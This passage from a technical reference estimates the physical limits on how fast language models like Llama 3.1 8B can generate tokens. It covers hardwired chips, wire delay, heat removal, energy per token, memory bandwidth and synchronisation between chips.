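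A dense chip isn't necessarily fast, however. Liu and colleagues save area partly by feeding in each number one bit at a time. An 8-bit number takes at least eight ticks to enter the circuit, or 8 nanoseconds at 1 GHz, but a million-fold speed-up allows only 1 nanosecond for the entire stage. Taalas has not said whether the HC1 does something similar. Its speed of almost 17,000 tokens per second per user leaves about 300 nanoseconds per stage, plenty of time to reuse circuits. The middle row of the table may be a safer guide for a machine that has to finish each stage in about a nanosecond.

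### What the HC1 gives up

The most obvious drawback is that the HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B. Customers can adjust the model a little with low-rank adapters, which are small extra matrices stored in the chip's rewritable memory. A different model needs a new chip, though not a completely new design. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, and Taalas says it can go from a finished model to working cards in two months.

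The weights are also less precise than in the software version. Taalas chief executive Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, his announcement of the chip, that the HC1 mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights and gives somewhat worse answers than the same model on ordinary AI chips. The next generation will use a standard 4-bit format.

Context length is also limited, because the attention cache changes with every token and so can't be stored in read-only memory. It needs SRAM, the rewritable memory on processors, which takes up a lot of area. In Liu and colleagues' design, 320 megabytes of SRAM cover 136 square millimetres. At that density and two bytes per number, the cache for 2,048 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take up about a seventh of the HC1's die, and the cache for 8,192 tokens more than half. The full 128,000 tokens that the model supports in software would need about nine dies for memory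 alone. Lower precision would shrink the cache by only a factor of two or four. Taalas measured the HC1's speed with about a thousand tokens of input and a thousand of output.

### Beyond the largest die

The largest ordinary dies are a little over 800 square millimetres, because a die has to fit within the field that a lithography machine prints at one time. The machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a photomask or reticle, onto one field of the wafer, then moves on to the next. The largest field is 26 by 33 millimetres. The Next Platform notes that the newest generation of machines, which print finer detail, will halve that area. Dies made on those machines will have to store weights about twice as densely to hold the same model.

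Larger models can spread over several dies. Taalas expects to fit 20 billion weights on each of its next chips, so a model with 175 billion would need nine. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their parts for each token. GPT-oss 120B, for instance, uses 4 of 128 experts in each layer. This saves arithmetic but not area, because each layer's experts are selected only when the token reaches that layer, so the machine has to keep all of them nearby.

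Cerebras, another AI chip company, makes a single chip from each wafer. Its second-generation chip, announced in 2021, measures 46,225 square millimetres, 57 times the area of the HC1, according to AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*. It has 850,000 small processors and 40 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Each processor has its own share of the memory and passes data to its neighbours, much as Bilardi and Preparata recommend for very large machines. A signal still needs about 32 nanoseconds to cross the chip's 215-millimetre width through wires with repeaters.

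Because the memory is rewritable, the same wafer can run many different models, but each model takes up more room. Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits per weight fills 40% of the memory. If it also takes up 40% of the wafer's area, it covers a square 136 millimetres wide, almost five times the width of the HC1.

A whole wafer at the HC1's density could hold about 450 billion weights, but it would be expensive to make. A hardwired model has different weights everywhere, so each field on the wafer needs its own photomasks, whereas Cerebras repeats the same pattern across the wafer. Liu and colleagues estimate that the masks for their simplest design, which needs more than 200 different sets, would cost $6 billion. The 16 chips in their final design differ only in a few upper wiring layers and share all the other masks, which lowers the estimate to $65 million.

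### A patch for each layer

Most signals don't have to cross the whole model. A layer needs only its own weights and the list from the layer before, so a designer can give each layer its own patch of silicon and place the patches in order. Arranging them in a loop puts the last layer next to the first, where the next token starts.

On the HC1's die, each of the 32 layers would get about 25 square millimetres, a square 5 millimetres wide. A stage uses only part of its layer's patch, but its inputs have to spread through that part and the sums have to come back out, so about one patch width per stage is a fair estimate. Moving on to the next patch adds a seventh. If *A* is the model's total area, each patch is √(*A* ÷ layers) wide, and

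distance per token ≈ 7 × layers × √(*A* ÷ layers) = 7 × √(*A* × layers)

For the HC1's area, this comes to 1.1 metres per token. If every stage had to cross the whole die, the distance would be 5.5 metres. The next table adds the travel time, at 150 picoseconds per millimetre, to the earlier estimate of 210 nanoseconds for the gates. It leaves out heat.

| Layout of Llama 3.1 8B | Distance per token | Travel time | Travel and gates | Speed-up |
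|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1's density, every stage crosses the die | 5.5 metres | 820 nanoseconds | 1,030 nanoseconds | 190,000 |
| A multiplier and adder per weight, one patch per layer | 4.3 metres | 640 nanoseconds | 850 nanoseconds | 230,000 |
| HC1's density, one patch per layer | 1.1 metres | 170 nanoseconds | 380 nanoseconds | 530,000 |

The last row combines the HC1's density with gates that finish every stage at full speed, and one chip may not be able to have both. So 200,000 to 500,000 seems more realistic than a million, though faster wires could raise that range.

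A single stream of text keeps only one layer busy at a time. Liu and colleagues' design has 36 layers with six pipeline stages each, so it can keep every stage busy by working on 216 texts at once. It spreads every layer across all 16 chips instead of giving each layer its own area. This divides the work evenly, but partial results have to travel between chips several times per layer.

The distance signals travel grows more slowly than the number of weights. A model with 175 billion weights and 96 layers, like OpenAI's GPT-3, has 22 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B and three times as many layers. At the HC1's density, with one patch per layer, its signals travel about 9 metres per token, eight times as far as in Llama 3.1 8B. That takes 1.4 microseconds. The gates in 96 layers add roughly 0.6 microseconds, so the speed-up is about 100,000.

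## How heat limits speed and trades against distance

The layouts that would run Llama 3.1 8B at 200,000 to 500,000 times human speed assume that gates switch as fast as they can and take up as little silicon as possible. Gates that fast and tightly packed may produce more heat than a chip can shed.

### What makes a chip hot

A gate outputs a one by charging the wire and transistors connected to its output, and a zero by draining them. If these have capacitance *C* and the supply voltage is *V*, the gate needs an amount of charge *CV*. The supply delivers that charge at voltage *V*, so the energy is *CV*². Half of it turns into heat in the transistors that do the charging. The other half stays on the wire until the gate drains it, and then becomes heat too. For a whole chip,

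power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

The capacitance is the total for all gates and wires, and the frequency is the clock rate. Activity is the average share of the capacitance that charges up in one clock cycle. Fieldhouse and Tang give a figure of 0.179 femtojoules for a small gate. At that energy, a chip with 13 billion gates and a 1 GHz clock would give off about 2,300 watts if every gate switched every cycle, and about 230 watts at an activity of 10%.

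Lowering the voltage saves the most energy, because energy use grows with the square of the voltage, but it also makes transistors slower. A faster clock therefore usually needs a higher voltage. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock rate, power grows with the cube of the clock rate, and a 10% faster clock takes 33% more power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, which relies on an unofficial source, Nvidia raised the power rating of Rubin, its newest AI chip, from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, partly to allow higher sustained clocks. If all the extra power went into the clock, the cube rule implies that it would run only about 9% faster.

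Chips also give off some heat when nothing is switching, because a transistor that is off still lets a little current through. This leakage grows as the chip warms up.

### Why clocks stopped rising

Until the mid-2000s, each new generation of chips could run at a higher clock rate without getting hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974, and engineers call the pattern Dennard scaling. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 70% of its old size and lowers the voltage in proportion. Capacitance falls to 70%, voltage squared falls to 49%, and the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. A gate's power is proportional to the product of these three quantities, so it falls to 49%. The gate's area also falls to 49%, so the heat per square centimetre stays the same.

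The pattern broke down because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which must fall along with the supply voltage if the transistor is to stay fast. But leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts the threshold drops. By the mid-2000s leakage made up a large share of a chip's power, and supply voltages levelled off at around 1 volt.

If the voltage stays fixed and the clock speeds up, the same shrink leaves each gate's power unchanged but halves its area, so the chip gives off twice as much heat per square centimetre as the last generation. Even at the old clock rate, heat per square centimetre rises by 43%. Manufacturers therefore kept the clock rate roughly constant and used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip.

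Constantin instead attributes the plateau to gates having become a single molecule wide, so that they could not get any narrower. This doesn't fit the timing well, because gates in 2004 were still tens of nanometres long. The insulating layer beneath them was only about a nanometre thick, but its main drawback was that current leaked through it, which added to the heat.

### How much heat a chip can shed

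A chip has to stay below a certain temperature. Above it, currents gradually displace the metal in the wires, transistors age faster, and materials that expand by different amounts crack or pull apart (Zhou, Zhou and Yue, 2026, *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design*). Electronics Cooling's *In-Package Direct-on-Chip Liquid Cooling with Lid-Compatible Manifold* (2025) gives 80 °C as the limit for reliable operation. Some chips tolerate a little over 100 °C.

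The important quantity is power density, the heat given off per unit of chip area. The table lists average power densities for three AI chips. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip gives off 15 kilowatts of heat, according to heise online. Rubin has two dies of the largest ordinary size, according to Wccftech's *Frore Systems Demos Liquidjet Coldplate*.

| Chip | Power | Silicon area | Watts per square centimetre |
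|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 200 watts | 815 square millimetres | 25 |
| Cerebras wafer | 15 kilowatts | 46,225 square millimetres | 32 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2.3 kilowatts | about 1,600 square millimetres | up to 140 |

Rubin's figure is a maximum because some of its power goes to the memory beside the two dies. For comparison, an 1,800-watt kitchen hotplate 18 centimetres across gives off about 7 watts per square centimetre. Electronics Cooling reports about 200 watts per square centimetre for AI chips at full rated power, with peaks near 1,000 in the busiest spots.

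Data centres remove this much heat by pumping liquid through a metal plate pressed against the chip. Researchers cool chips better by putting the water in direct contact with the silicon. Electronics Cooling describes a device that sprays water through 25 small holes onto a heater one centimetre square. With enough flow, it kept the surface below 80 °C at 300 watts per square centimetre. Each watt per square centimetre warmed the surface by about an eighth of a degree above the incoming water. At that rate, water at 20 °C could remove about 480 watts per square centimetre before the surface reached 80 °C.

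Data centre operators often prefer warmer water. Nvidia's Rubin racks use liquid at 45 °C because outside air can usually cool it again without a refrigeration unit, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). With water starting at 45 °C, the same spray device could remove only 280 watts per square centimetre.

The highest laboratory figures for heat removal come from channels cut into the chip. *Highly energy-efficient manifold microchannel for cooling electronics* (2026), from the Korean university KAIST, reports that room-temperature water removed more than 2,000 watts per square centimetre while the chip stayed below 100 °C. Babar (2025), in *Next-Gen Cooling*, reports that a team at Peking University reached 3,000 watts per square centimetre with three layers of channels. Pumping the water took only 0.9 watts per square centimetre, so pumping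 power is not what limits this kind of cooling.

These records don't carry over directly to a large AI chip. The KAIST chip measured 5 by 5 millimetres, according to Digital Today, so 2,000 watts per square centimetre came to a total of about 500 watts. The Peking team was targeting power electronics, where chips may run much hotter than processors. *Two-Phase Boiling in a Replaceable Embedded Heat Sink* (Huo and Sun, 2025) reports removing up to 2,500 watts per square centimetre with boiling water, but from silicon carbide, which can work above 175 °C.

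Results are more modest on packages that more closely resemble an AI chip. The chip manufacturer TSMC has removed over 3 kilowatts of heat with water flowing directly over the silicon. All About Circuits reports that TSMC's prototype reaches 150 °C at 4 kilowatts, while the start-up KoolMicro reports 83 °C for its own prototype at the same load. The cooling firm Frore showed a plate that handled 600 watts per square centimetre, but only at a hot spot.

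For a whole machine, 100 watts per square centimetre is a reasonable estimate of how much heat current cooling can remove, and 1,000 is optimistic but conceivable. Better cooling already makes chips faster. Frore says its cooling plate lowers the temperature of Nvidia's Rubin GPU by 10 °C and can raise performance by up to 15% (Tom's Hardware, *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C*).

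### Why stacks trap heat

Stacking circuits shortens the wires, but the heat from every layer still leaves through the same top surface, and heat from the bottom layer has to pass through all the others first. Zhou and colleagues name the narrow path for heat and the thermal resistance between layers as reasons stacks are hard to cool.

The problem grows faster than the number of layers. If each of *m* layers gives off *p* watts per square centimetre, the joint just below the top layer carries the heat of *m* − 1 layers, the next one down carries the heat of *m* − 2, and so on. With a thermal resistance *R* at each joint, the bottom layer is hotter than the top one by

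temperature difference = *pR* × *m*(*m* − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose someone stacked HC1 chips, each giving off 25 watts per square centimetre, and each joint added 0.02 °C for every watt per square centimetre passing through it. The bottom chip would be 3 °C hotter than the top one in a stack of four, and 60 °C hotter in a stack of sixteen. The top surface of the taller stack would also have to shed 400 watts per square centimetre. With the spray device and water at 20 °C, its bottom chip would reach about 130 °C, compared with 36 °C in the stack of four. Running coolant between the layers would help, but the channels would make the stack thicker.

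Memory makers already face this problem, because AI chips use stacks of memory dies to supply data quickly. Memory is especially sensitive to heat. Constantin explains that stored data fades faster when the chip is warm, so the chip has to refresh it more often, which produces more heat. She thought 12 layers might be the limit. The industry now expects about 20, according to 钛媒体's *芯片冷却，涌现大量“黑科技”* (2026), a Chinese trade article that calls heat the main bottleneck. It reports that the memory maker SK hynix is adding heat-conducting silicon beside the stack, which the company says lowers thermal resistance by 30%.

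*Researchers turn HBM on its side to tackle AI memory’s heat wall* (Uko, 2026) describes Korean and Japanese proposals to stand the memory dies on edge, though neither has yet proved practical. Samsung's long-term plan is to put memory directly on top of the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory*. This gives the shortest wires, but the processor's heat must then pass through the memory unless it can leave from below.

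### The energy of one token

Once the energy needed for each token is known, a cooling limit becomes a speed limit:

power = energy per token × tokens per second

The HC1 card draws about 200 watts, according to The Next Platform. At 17,000 tokens per second, that is about 12 millijoules per token. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, citing EE Times, gives about 250 watts, or about 15 millijoules per token. The chip may also be slightly slower in everyday use, since CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports getting 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second on ordinary questions.

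A larger uncertainty is how many users share the power. The speed of 17,000 tokens per second is for one user, but Taalas's announcement doesn't give the number of users sharing the 200 watts. The Next Platform notes that the chip doesn't need to group users together to be fast, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that both figures could describe a single user. If every layer has its own circuits, as many as 32 users could be on the chip at once, each in a different layer, and the energy could be as low as 0.4 millijoules per token. The figure of 12 millijoules assumes one user, so it is a cautious estimate.

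A million-fold speed-up would mean 5 million tokens per second. At 12 millijoules per token, the HC1 would give off about 59 kilowatts, or 7.2 kilowatts per square centimetre. That is more than twice the Peking record and slightly more than the Sun's surface radiates from the same area. The chip would need about 42 litres of cooling water per minute, even if the water could warm by 20 °C on its way through.

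The next table gives the highest speed each level of cooling could support, assuming a die the size of the HC1 and 12 millijoules per token.

| Heat removed per square centimetre | Tokens per second | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 watts | 69,000 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 watts | 690,000 | 140,000 |
| 3,000 watts | 2.1 million | 420,000 |

If 32 users share the power, all these speeds are 32 times higher, and a million-fold speed-up needs only about 225 watts per square centimetre. Using the HC1 as evidence for a very large speed-up therefore requires knowing its energy per token.

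A chip's total power is a poor guide to its speed, because a design that uses less energy per token can be both cooler and faster. *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* (Tom's Hardware) compares OpenAI's 700-watt Jalapeño chip with an Nvidia chip that draws twice as much power. Jalapeño reportedly has up to 3.6 times lower latency.

### How far energy could fall

Physics sets a minimum for the energy of some operations. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least

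energy = *kT* ln 2

as heat. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Adding or multiplying two numbers usually erases bits, because the result has fewer bits than the two inputs combined. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that the chips of early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, roughly three million times fewer.

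Nvidia's figures for Rubin are slightly better. ServeTheHome reports 2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 4-bit numbers in a 100-megawatt data centre. That is 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule, or 0.05 picojoules per operation, which is still more than a million times the minimum.

If one user accounts for all the HC1's power, the chip uses about 0.74 picojoules per operation, 15 times as much as Rubin, based on 16 billion operations per token. Rubin's figure is a peak that assumes enough users to keep every circuit busy, and Rubin is made in a newer process. Even so, it would be surprising if a chip built for a single model were so much less efficient. Either several users share the HC1's power, or much of it goes to idle or leaking circuits.

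Chips with transistors like today's are unlikely to get near Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that current technology has room for about a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency. They add that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go below the limit. But known reversible circuits save energy by moving charge slowly, so they are better suited to running many computations side by side than to finishing one chain quickly.

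### A floor set by heat and distance together

If a chip can't shed its heat, the designer can make it larger. At 100 watts per square centimetre, shedding 59 kilowatts takes 590 square centimetres, a square 24 centimetres wide. But a signal in a fast repeated wire, at 100 picoseconds per millimetre, takes 24 nanoseconds to cross that square, and a million-fold speed-up allows only 1 nanosecond per stage. The longer travel time slows the chip down, so it produces less heat and can be somewhat smaller. The best size is therefore larger than the original chip but less than 24 centimetres wide.

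The following formula for that size and the speed it allows is this reference's own estimate, not a published result. It assumes a flat, square machine of width *w* that works on one stream of text:

- *T* is the time per token.
- *E* is the energy per token.
- *q* is the heat that the cooling can remove per unit of area.
- *n* is the number of times per token that signals cross the machine.
- *v* is the speed of the signals.

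The machine gives off *E* ÷ *T* watts, and its cooling can remove *qw*². It therefore needs an area of at least

*w*² = *E* ÷ (*qT*)

Signals need at least *nw* ÷ *v* to make all their crossings, so *T* ≥ *nw* ÷ *v*. Squaring this and putting in the area gives *T*² ≥ *n*²*E* ÷ (*qTv*²). Multiplying both sides by *T* and taking the cube root gives the shortest possible time:

*T* = (*n*²*E* ÷ (*qv*²))^(1/3)

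For Llama 3.1 8B, we assume one crossing for each of the 192 stages, 12 millijoules per token, heat removal of 100 watts per square centimetre, and wires that take 100 picoseconds per millimetre. *T* is then about 1.6 microseconds, or 120,000 times human speed. The machine would be about 8.6 centimetres wide and give off 7.3 kilowatts. The weights would fit on the HC1's die, but the machine would need nine times that area to get rid of the heat.

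If signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, *T* would be about 170 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 1.2 million times human speed. Signals would be 30 times as fast, but the time per token would fall only about tenfold, because a faster machine gives off more heat and so has to be larger.

### Changing the assumptions

Because of the cube root, an eightfold error in energy or cooling changes the time by only a factor of two. The table changes one assumption at a time.

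| Assumption changed | Time per token | Speed-up | Width | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 microseconds | 120,000 | 8.6 cm | 7.3 kilowatts |
| Wires at 150 picoseconds per millimetre | 2.2 microseconds | 93,000 | 7.5 cm | 5.6 kilowatts |
| Cooling at 1,000 watts per square centimetre | 0.76 microseconds | 260,000 | 4.0 cm | 16 kilowatts |
| A separate patch for each layer | 0.52 microseconds | 390,000 | 15 cm | 23 kilowatts |
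| Transmission lines at 14 picoseconds per millimetre | 0.44 microseconds | 450,000 | 16 cm | 27 kilowatts |
| Light in a vacuum | 0.17 microseconds | 1.2 million | 27 cm | 71 kilowatts |

Giving each layer its own patch helps a great deal and needs no new technology. With 32 patches, every crossing is √32 times shorter. This divides *n*² by 32 in the formula, so the result improves by a factor of about 3.2, the cube root of 32. Only one patch is active at a time, but each layer runs for only about 16 nanoseconds. In that time the silicon around the transistors warms by less than a degree, so the cooling only has to handle the average heat output.

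According to the formula, a thousandfold cut in energy per token makes the machine only ten times faster, and the 200-fold improvement in Epoch's estimate makes it less than six times faster. The formula overstates even these gains because it leaves out the space the weights need. With a thousandfold cut, the ideal machine would be less than a centimetre wide, but at the HC1's density the weights need a square 2.9 centimetres wide. Crossing that square 192 times takes about 550 nanoseconds, however little energy each token uses. Once the energy per token has fallen about 27-fold, further savings no longer increase speed unless the weights also get smaller, the wires get faster or the layout improves.

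The formula also applies to stacked chips as long as the heat leaves through the top, because a stack then needs the same footprint as a flat chip with the same power. Cooling both faces would double *q* and make the machine 1.26 times as fast. Running coolant through the whole stack could help more, since the amount of heat it can remove would grow with the stack's volume.

The formula treats the energy per token as fixed. But longer wires have more capacitance, so a machine that spreads out uses more energy to move data, which makes the estimate too optimistic. Part of the HC1's power is leakage, and a machine that finishes each token sooner loses less energy to leakage per token, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. Because of the cube root in the formula, neither effect is likely to change the estimate much.

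The formula also leaves out the gates' delay, which is about 210 nanoseconds per token. Without a heat limit, the fastest layout of Llama 3.1 8B took 380 nanoseconds per token, a speed-up of 530,000. That layout has one patch per layer at the HC1's density and wires with a delay of 150 picoseconds per millimetre. If its cooling removes 100 watts per square centimetre, the machine has to grow to about 134 square centimetres, which raises the time to 900 nanoseconds and lowers the speed-up to about 220,000. With cooling at 1,000 watts per square centimetre, the speed-up is about 400,000.

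Larger models lose more of their speed-up to heat, because they need more energy per token as well as more steps. If a model with 175 billion weights and 96 layers uses as much energy per weight as the HC1, each token takes about 260 millijoules. With one patch per layer and 100 watts per square centimetre, the time per token is about 3.5 microseconds, and the speed-up drops from 100,000 to about 58,000. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size would lose less, because it does less arithmetic per token and so gives off less heat.

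## Estimating time per token with real memory and many chips

Physical limits would allow Llama 3.1 8B to run at roughly 200,000 times human speed on a well-cooled chip with the weights built in. As ordinary software on an Nvidia H100, it can run at only about 12 times human speed, based on timings of about 16 milliseconds per token for a single user. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) reports those timings. Arithmetic takes a tiny part of that time, and the rest goes to fetching weights from separate memory and starting one operation after another. A model spread over several chips also loses time whenever the chips combine their results.

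### Reading the weights for every token

The H100 keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the processor. The weights wouldn't fit on the processor itself. At the SRAM density in Liu and colleagues' design, the 16 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 8B would cover about 6,800 square millimetres, more than eight times the area of the largest ordinary die.

Patel and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that when the model writes for one user, the processor uses each weight only once before it has to fetch it again. A 2-byte weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. An H100 could do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

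This gives a simple upper bound on speed:

tokens per second per user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (size of weights + size of attention cache)

Bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory per second. For the H100 it is 3,350 gigabytes per second, so reading the 16 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 8B takes 4.8 milliseconds. That limits the model to about 209 tokens per second, or 42 times human speed. The arithmetic alone would take 16 microseconds per token. Long texts lower the limit because the processor must also read the cache for each token. At 128,000 tokens the cache is 17.2 gigabytes, slightly more than the weights, and the limit drops to about 100 tokens per second.

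Some hardware gets close to the bound. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) reports 15.4 milliseconds per token for Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, on an RTX 4090 gaming card. At that rate, the card runs at about 90% of the speed its bandwidth allows. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights cut the time almost exactly in half, to 7.8 milliseconds.

Fewer bits per weight don't always help this much. On Nvidia's L4, a slower data-centre chip, Chen cut another 7-billion-weight model from 16 bits per weight to 4, which should have made it nearly four times as fast. The time per token fell from 62 milliseconds to 59, 45 or 17, depending on the software package.

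### Combining results between chips

Eight H100s can read the weights eight times as fast as one if every layer is split across all of them. In a dot product of 4,096 terms, for example, each chip can multiply and add up 512 terms. The chips then have to combine their eight partial sums, and every chip needs the total before it can start the next stage. Engineers call this step an all-reduce.

The chips exchange very little data. A list of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each is 8 kilobytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second could send in 80 nanoseconds. Most of the delay is the fixed time needed to set up and coordinate the exchange. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* reports that one standard method in Nvidia's communication library takes 30 microseconds to combine even a single byte on a server with eight H100s. Three synchronisations in each of 32 layers therefore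 take 2.9 milliseconds per token, while the eight chips need only 0.6 milliseconds to read the weights.

The delay also depends on the pattern of messages. If 16 chips pass partial sums around a ring, they need 15 steps to add them up and 15 more to share the totals. In recursive doubling, each chip swaps sums with a partner, then with a chip from another pair, and so on, until all 16 have the total after four steps. Singhania (2026) presents a version of this method for Nvidia chips, because the standard communication library slows down badly when servers exchange the small messages used in text generation. *Beyond NCCL*, from the PSSG research group at the University of Maryland, reports that a common way of dividing a model among servers made responses slower as the number of chips grew.

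Network designers often aim for much lower speeds than a thousandfold claim requires. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) uses an example target of 10 to 25 milliseconds per token, which is 8 to 20 times human speed. If synchronisation is allowed a tenth of that time, each exchange has 4 to 10 microseconds. A thousandfold speed-up of Llama 3.1 8B leaves about 2 microseconds per exchange, even if nothing else takes any time.

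### The LIMINAL estimate for large models

Davies and colleagues, at Nvidia, combined these delays in a formula they call LIMINAL:

time per token = the larger of compute time and memory time + exposed delay

Only the larger of the first two counts, because a chip can multiply by some weights while it fetches the next ones. Exposed delay is waiting that overlaps with nothing else. For a model like Llama it is nearly all synchronisation:

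exposed delay = layers × synchronisations per layer × delay per synchronisation

The study assumes three synchronisations per layer. It allows 200 nanoseconds for each in a group of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in a larger group, based on delays that fast links have already achieved.

Llama 405B has 126 layers, so it needs 378 synchronisations per token, three per layer. In a large group of chips, these take 567 microseconds, which limits the speed to about 1,760 tokens per second, or 350 times human speed, even with unlimited memory bandwidth. A small group spends only 76 microseconds per token on synchronisation but reads the weights more slowly. With today's HBM and a text of about 4,000 tokens, the study gives 86 tokens per second for 8 chips and 776 for 128, so 16 times as many chips make the model about nine times as fast.

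The next table applies the formula to Llama 405B, using the study's bandwidths, 8-bit weights and a short text. Each layer is spread over 128 chips, or over one wafer in the last row.

| Where the weights are | Bandwidth per chip or wafer | Reading time | Synchronisation time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e, beside the processor | 4 terabytes per second | 790 microseconds | 567 microseconds | 740 |
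| HBM4, its successor | 18 terabytes per second | 176 microseconds | 567 microseconds | 1,350 |
| Memory stacked on the processor | 30 terabytes per second | 105 microseconds | 567 microseconds | 1,490 |
| SRAM on the processor | 117 terabytes per second | 27 microseconds | 567 microseconds | 1,680 |
| SRAM on a whole wafer | 2,250 terabytes per second | 180 microseconds | 302 microseconds | 2,070 |

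SRAM has 29 times the bandwidth of HBM3e but is only 2.3 times as fast here, because synchronisation takes up 95% of its time per token. The wafer reads memory more slowly than 128 SRAM chips but is still faster overall, because the study assumes it can synchronise in 800 nanoseconds. SRAM chips also hold only 512 megabytes each, so the model needs about 800 of them.

Davies and colleagues similarly find that large models on HBM3e stay below 1,000 tokens per second for long texts, while faster kinds of memory reach 1,500 to 2,800. They conclude that hardware can easily pass 2,000 tokens per second per user, or 400 times human speed. Reaching 10,000, or 2,000 times human speed, would take smaller models, shorter texts or other changes to the algorithm. The study's newest version, *LIMINAL*, also puts the limit for hardware alone at about 10,000.

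That conclusion is about large models. In a small group of chips, Llama 3.1 8B needs only 19 microseconds of synchronisation per token, which would allow 52,000 tokens per second. Taalas's HC1, which fits the whole model on one die, already generates almost 17,000 tokens per second.

Sankaralingam, who co-wrote the study, has since raised some of its figures in *Serving Intelligence*. He gives 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per second for most large models on 128 chips, though Llama 405B stays at 780. DeepSeek-V3 rises from 661 to 2,400, probably mainly because the original calculation assumed that the machine reads all of the model's experts for every token, while the newer one seems to count only those the token uses. According to his slides, established technology can reach 5,000 tokens per second, but 50,000 to 100,000 would need new algorithms.

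The formula assumes that chips always fetch weights in time and that software adds no delay. In an early check on an H100, one large matrix multiplication took 736 microseconds instead of the predicted 146, partly because it took time to start. A detailed simulation of a commercial chip gave between 44% and 64% of the predicted speeds. The newest version reports an average error of 7.6% against existing hardware, so the formula may describe well-tuned systems much better than the early check suggested. Still, its predicted speeds for future machines are best read as upper limits.

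### Why adding chips stops helping

LIMINAL uses the same synchronisation delay for 128 chips as for 16. Other estimates of how far a model can be spread across chips treat this delay very differently.

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt analysed how quickly a model could run if an operator cut each matrix into square blocks and gave each block to a different chip. If the width and height of the blocks and the number of texts processed together all shrink *k*-fold, each chip has *k*³ times less arithmetic to do but only *k*² times less data to move. Moving data then limits the speed, so each matrix multiplication finishes *k*² times sooner and the chip's arithmetic circuits are busy for only 1/*k* of the time. Halving this utilisation therefore makes the model four times as fast and doubles the cost per token. The same reasoning underlies the rule for swapping *k*³ copies of a model for one that runs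 *k*² times as fast.

Steinhardt estimated that a multiplication on fully used A100s would take about 1 microsecond. He raised this to 4 or 5 microseconds to allow for imperfect use and about 1.5 microseconds of fixed delay. A model with 160 multiplications in a row would then need about 0.7 milliseconds per pass, which is nearly 300 times human speed.

If operators can keep trading cost for speed like this, it is odd that they don't serve models much faster. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, offers an explanation. (He is the same Erdil who argued that a giant chip would need a slow clock.) Steinhardt had mentioned fixed delays but left them out of his main formula. Erdil added them and let them grow with the number of chips. For a short text, his simplest version is

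time per token = layers × 4 × 2*h* × (√*N* − 1) + weights ÷ (*N* × bandwidth)

*N* is the number of chips and *h* is the time a message takes to travel between neighbouring chips, about 1 microsecond. Erdil counts four synchronisations per layer. Because he splits each matrix along both rows and columns, only √*N* chips contribute to each sum. Passing partial sums around a ring of √*N* chips and then sharing the totals takes 2 × (√*N* − 1) steps.

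The first term rises as chips are added and the second falls. For Llama 3.1 8B on H100s with 16-bit weights, the formula gives:

| Chips | Synchronisation | Reading weights | Tokens per second | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.79 milliseconds | 209 | 42 |
| 4 | 0.26 milliseconds | 1.20 milliseconds | 690 | 140 |
| 11 | 0.59 milliseconds | 0.44 milliseconds | 970 | 190 |
| 64 | 1.79 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds | 540 | 110 |
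| 256 | 3.84 milliseconds | 0.02 milliseconds | 260 | 52 |

About 11 chips give the highest speed, and 256 are hardly faster than one. With that many chips, an operator would replace the ring with something faster, so the last rows underestimate the speed. As a rough check, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips in 2024 served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second, or 40% of the maximum in the table.

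With the best number of chips, the shortest time per token is

*T* = 3 × (*S*²*M*)^(1/3) − 2*S*

Here *M* is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and *S* is layers × 4 × *h*. *M* is inversely proportional to bandwidth, so speed rises with about the cube root of bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth makes the model only about 26% faster, and making the model twice as fast takes roughly eight times the bandwidth.

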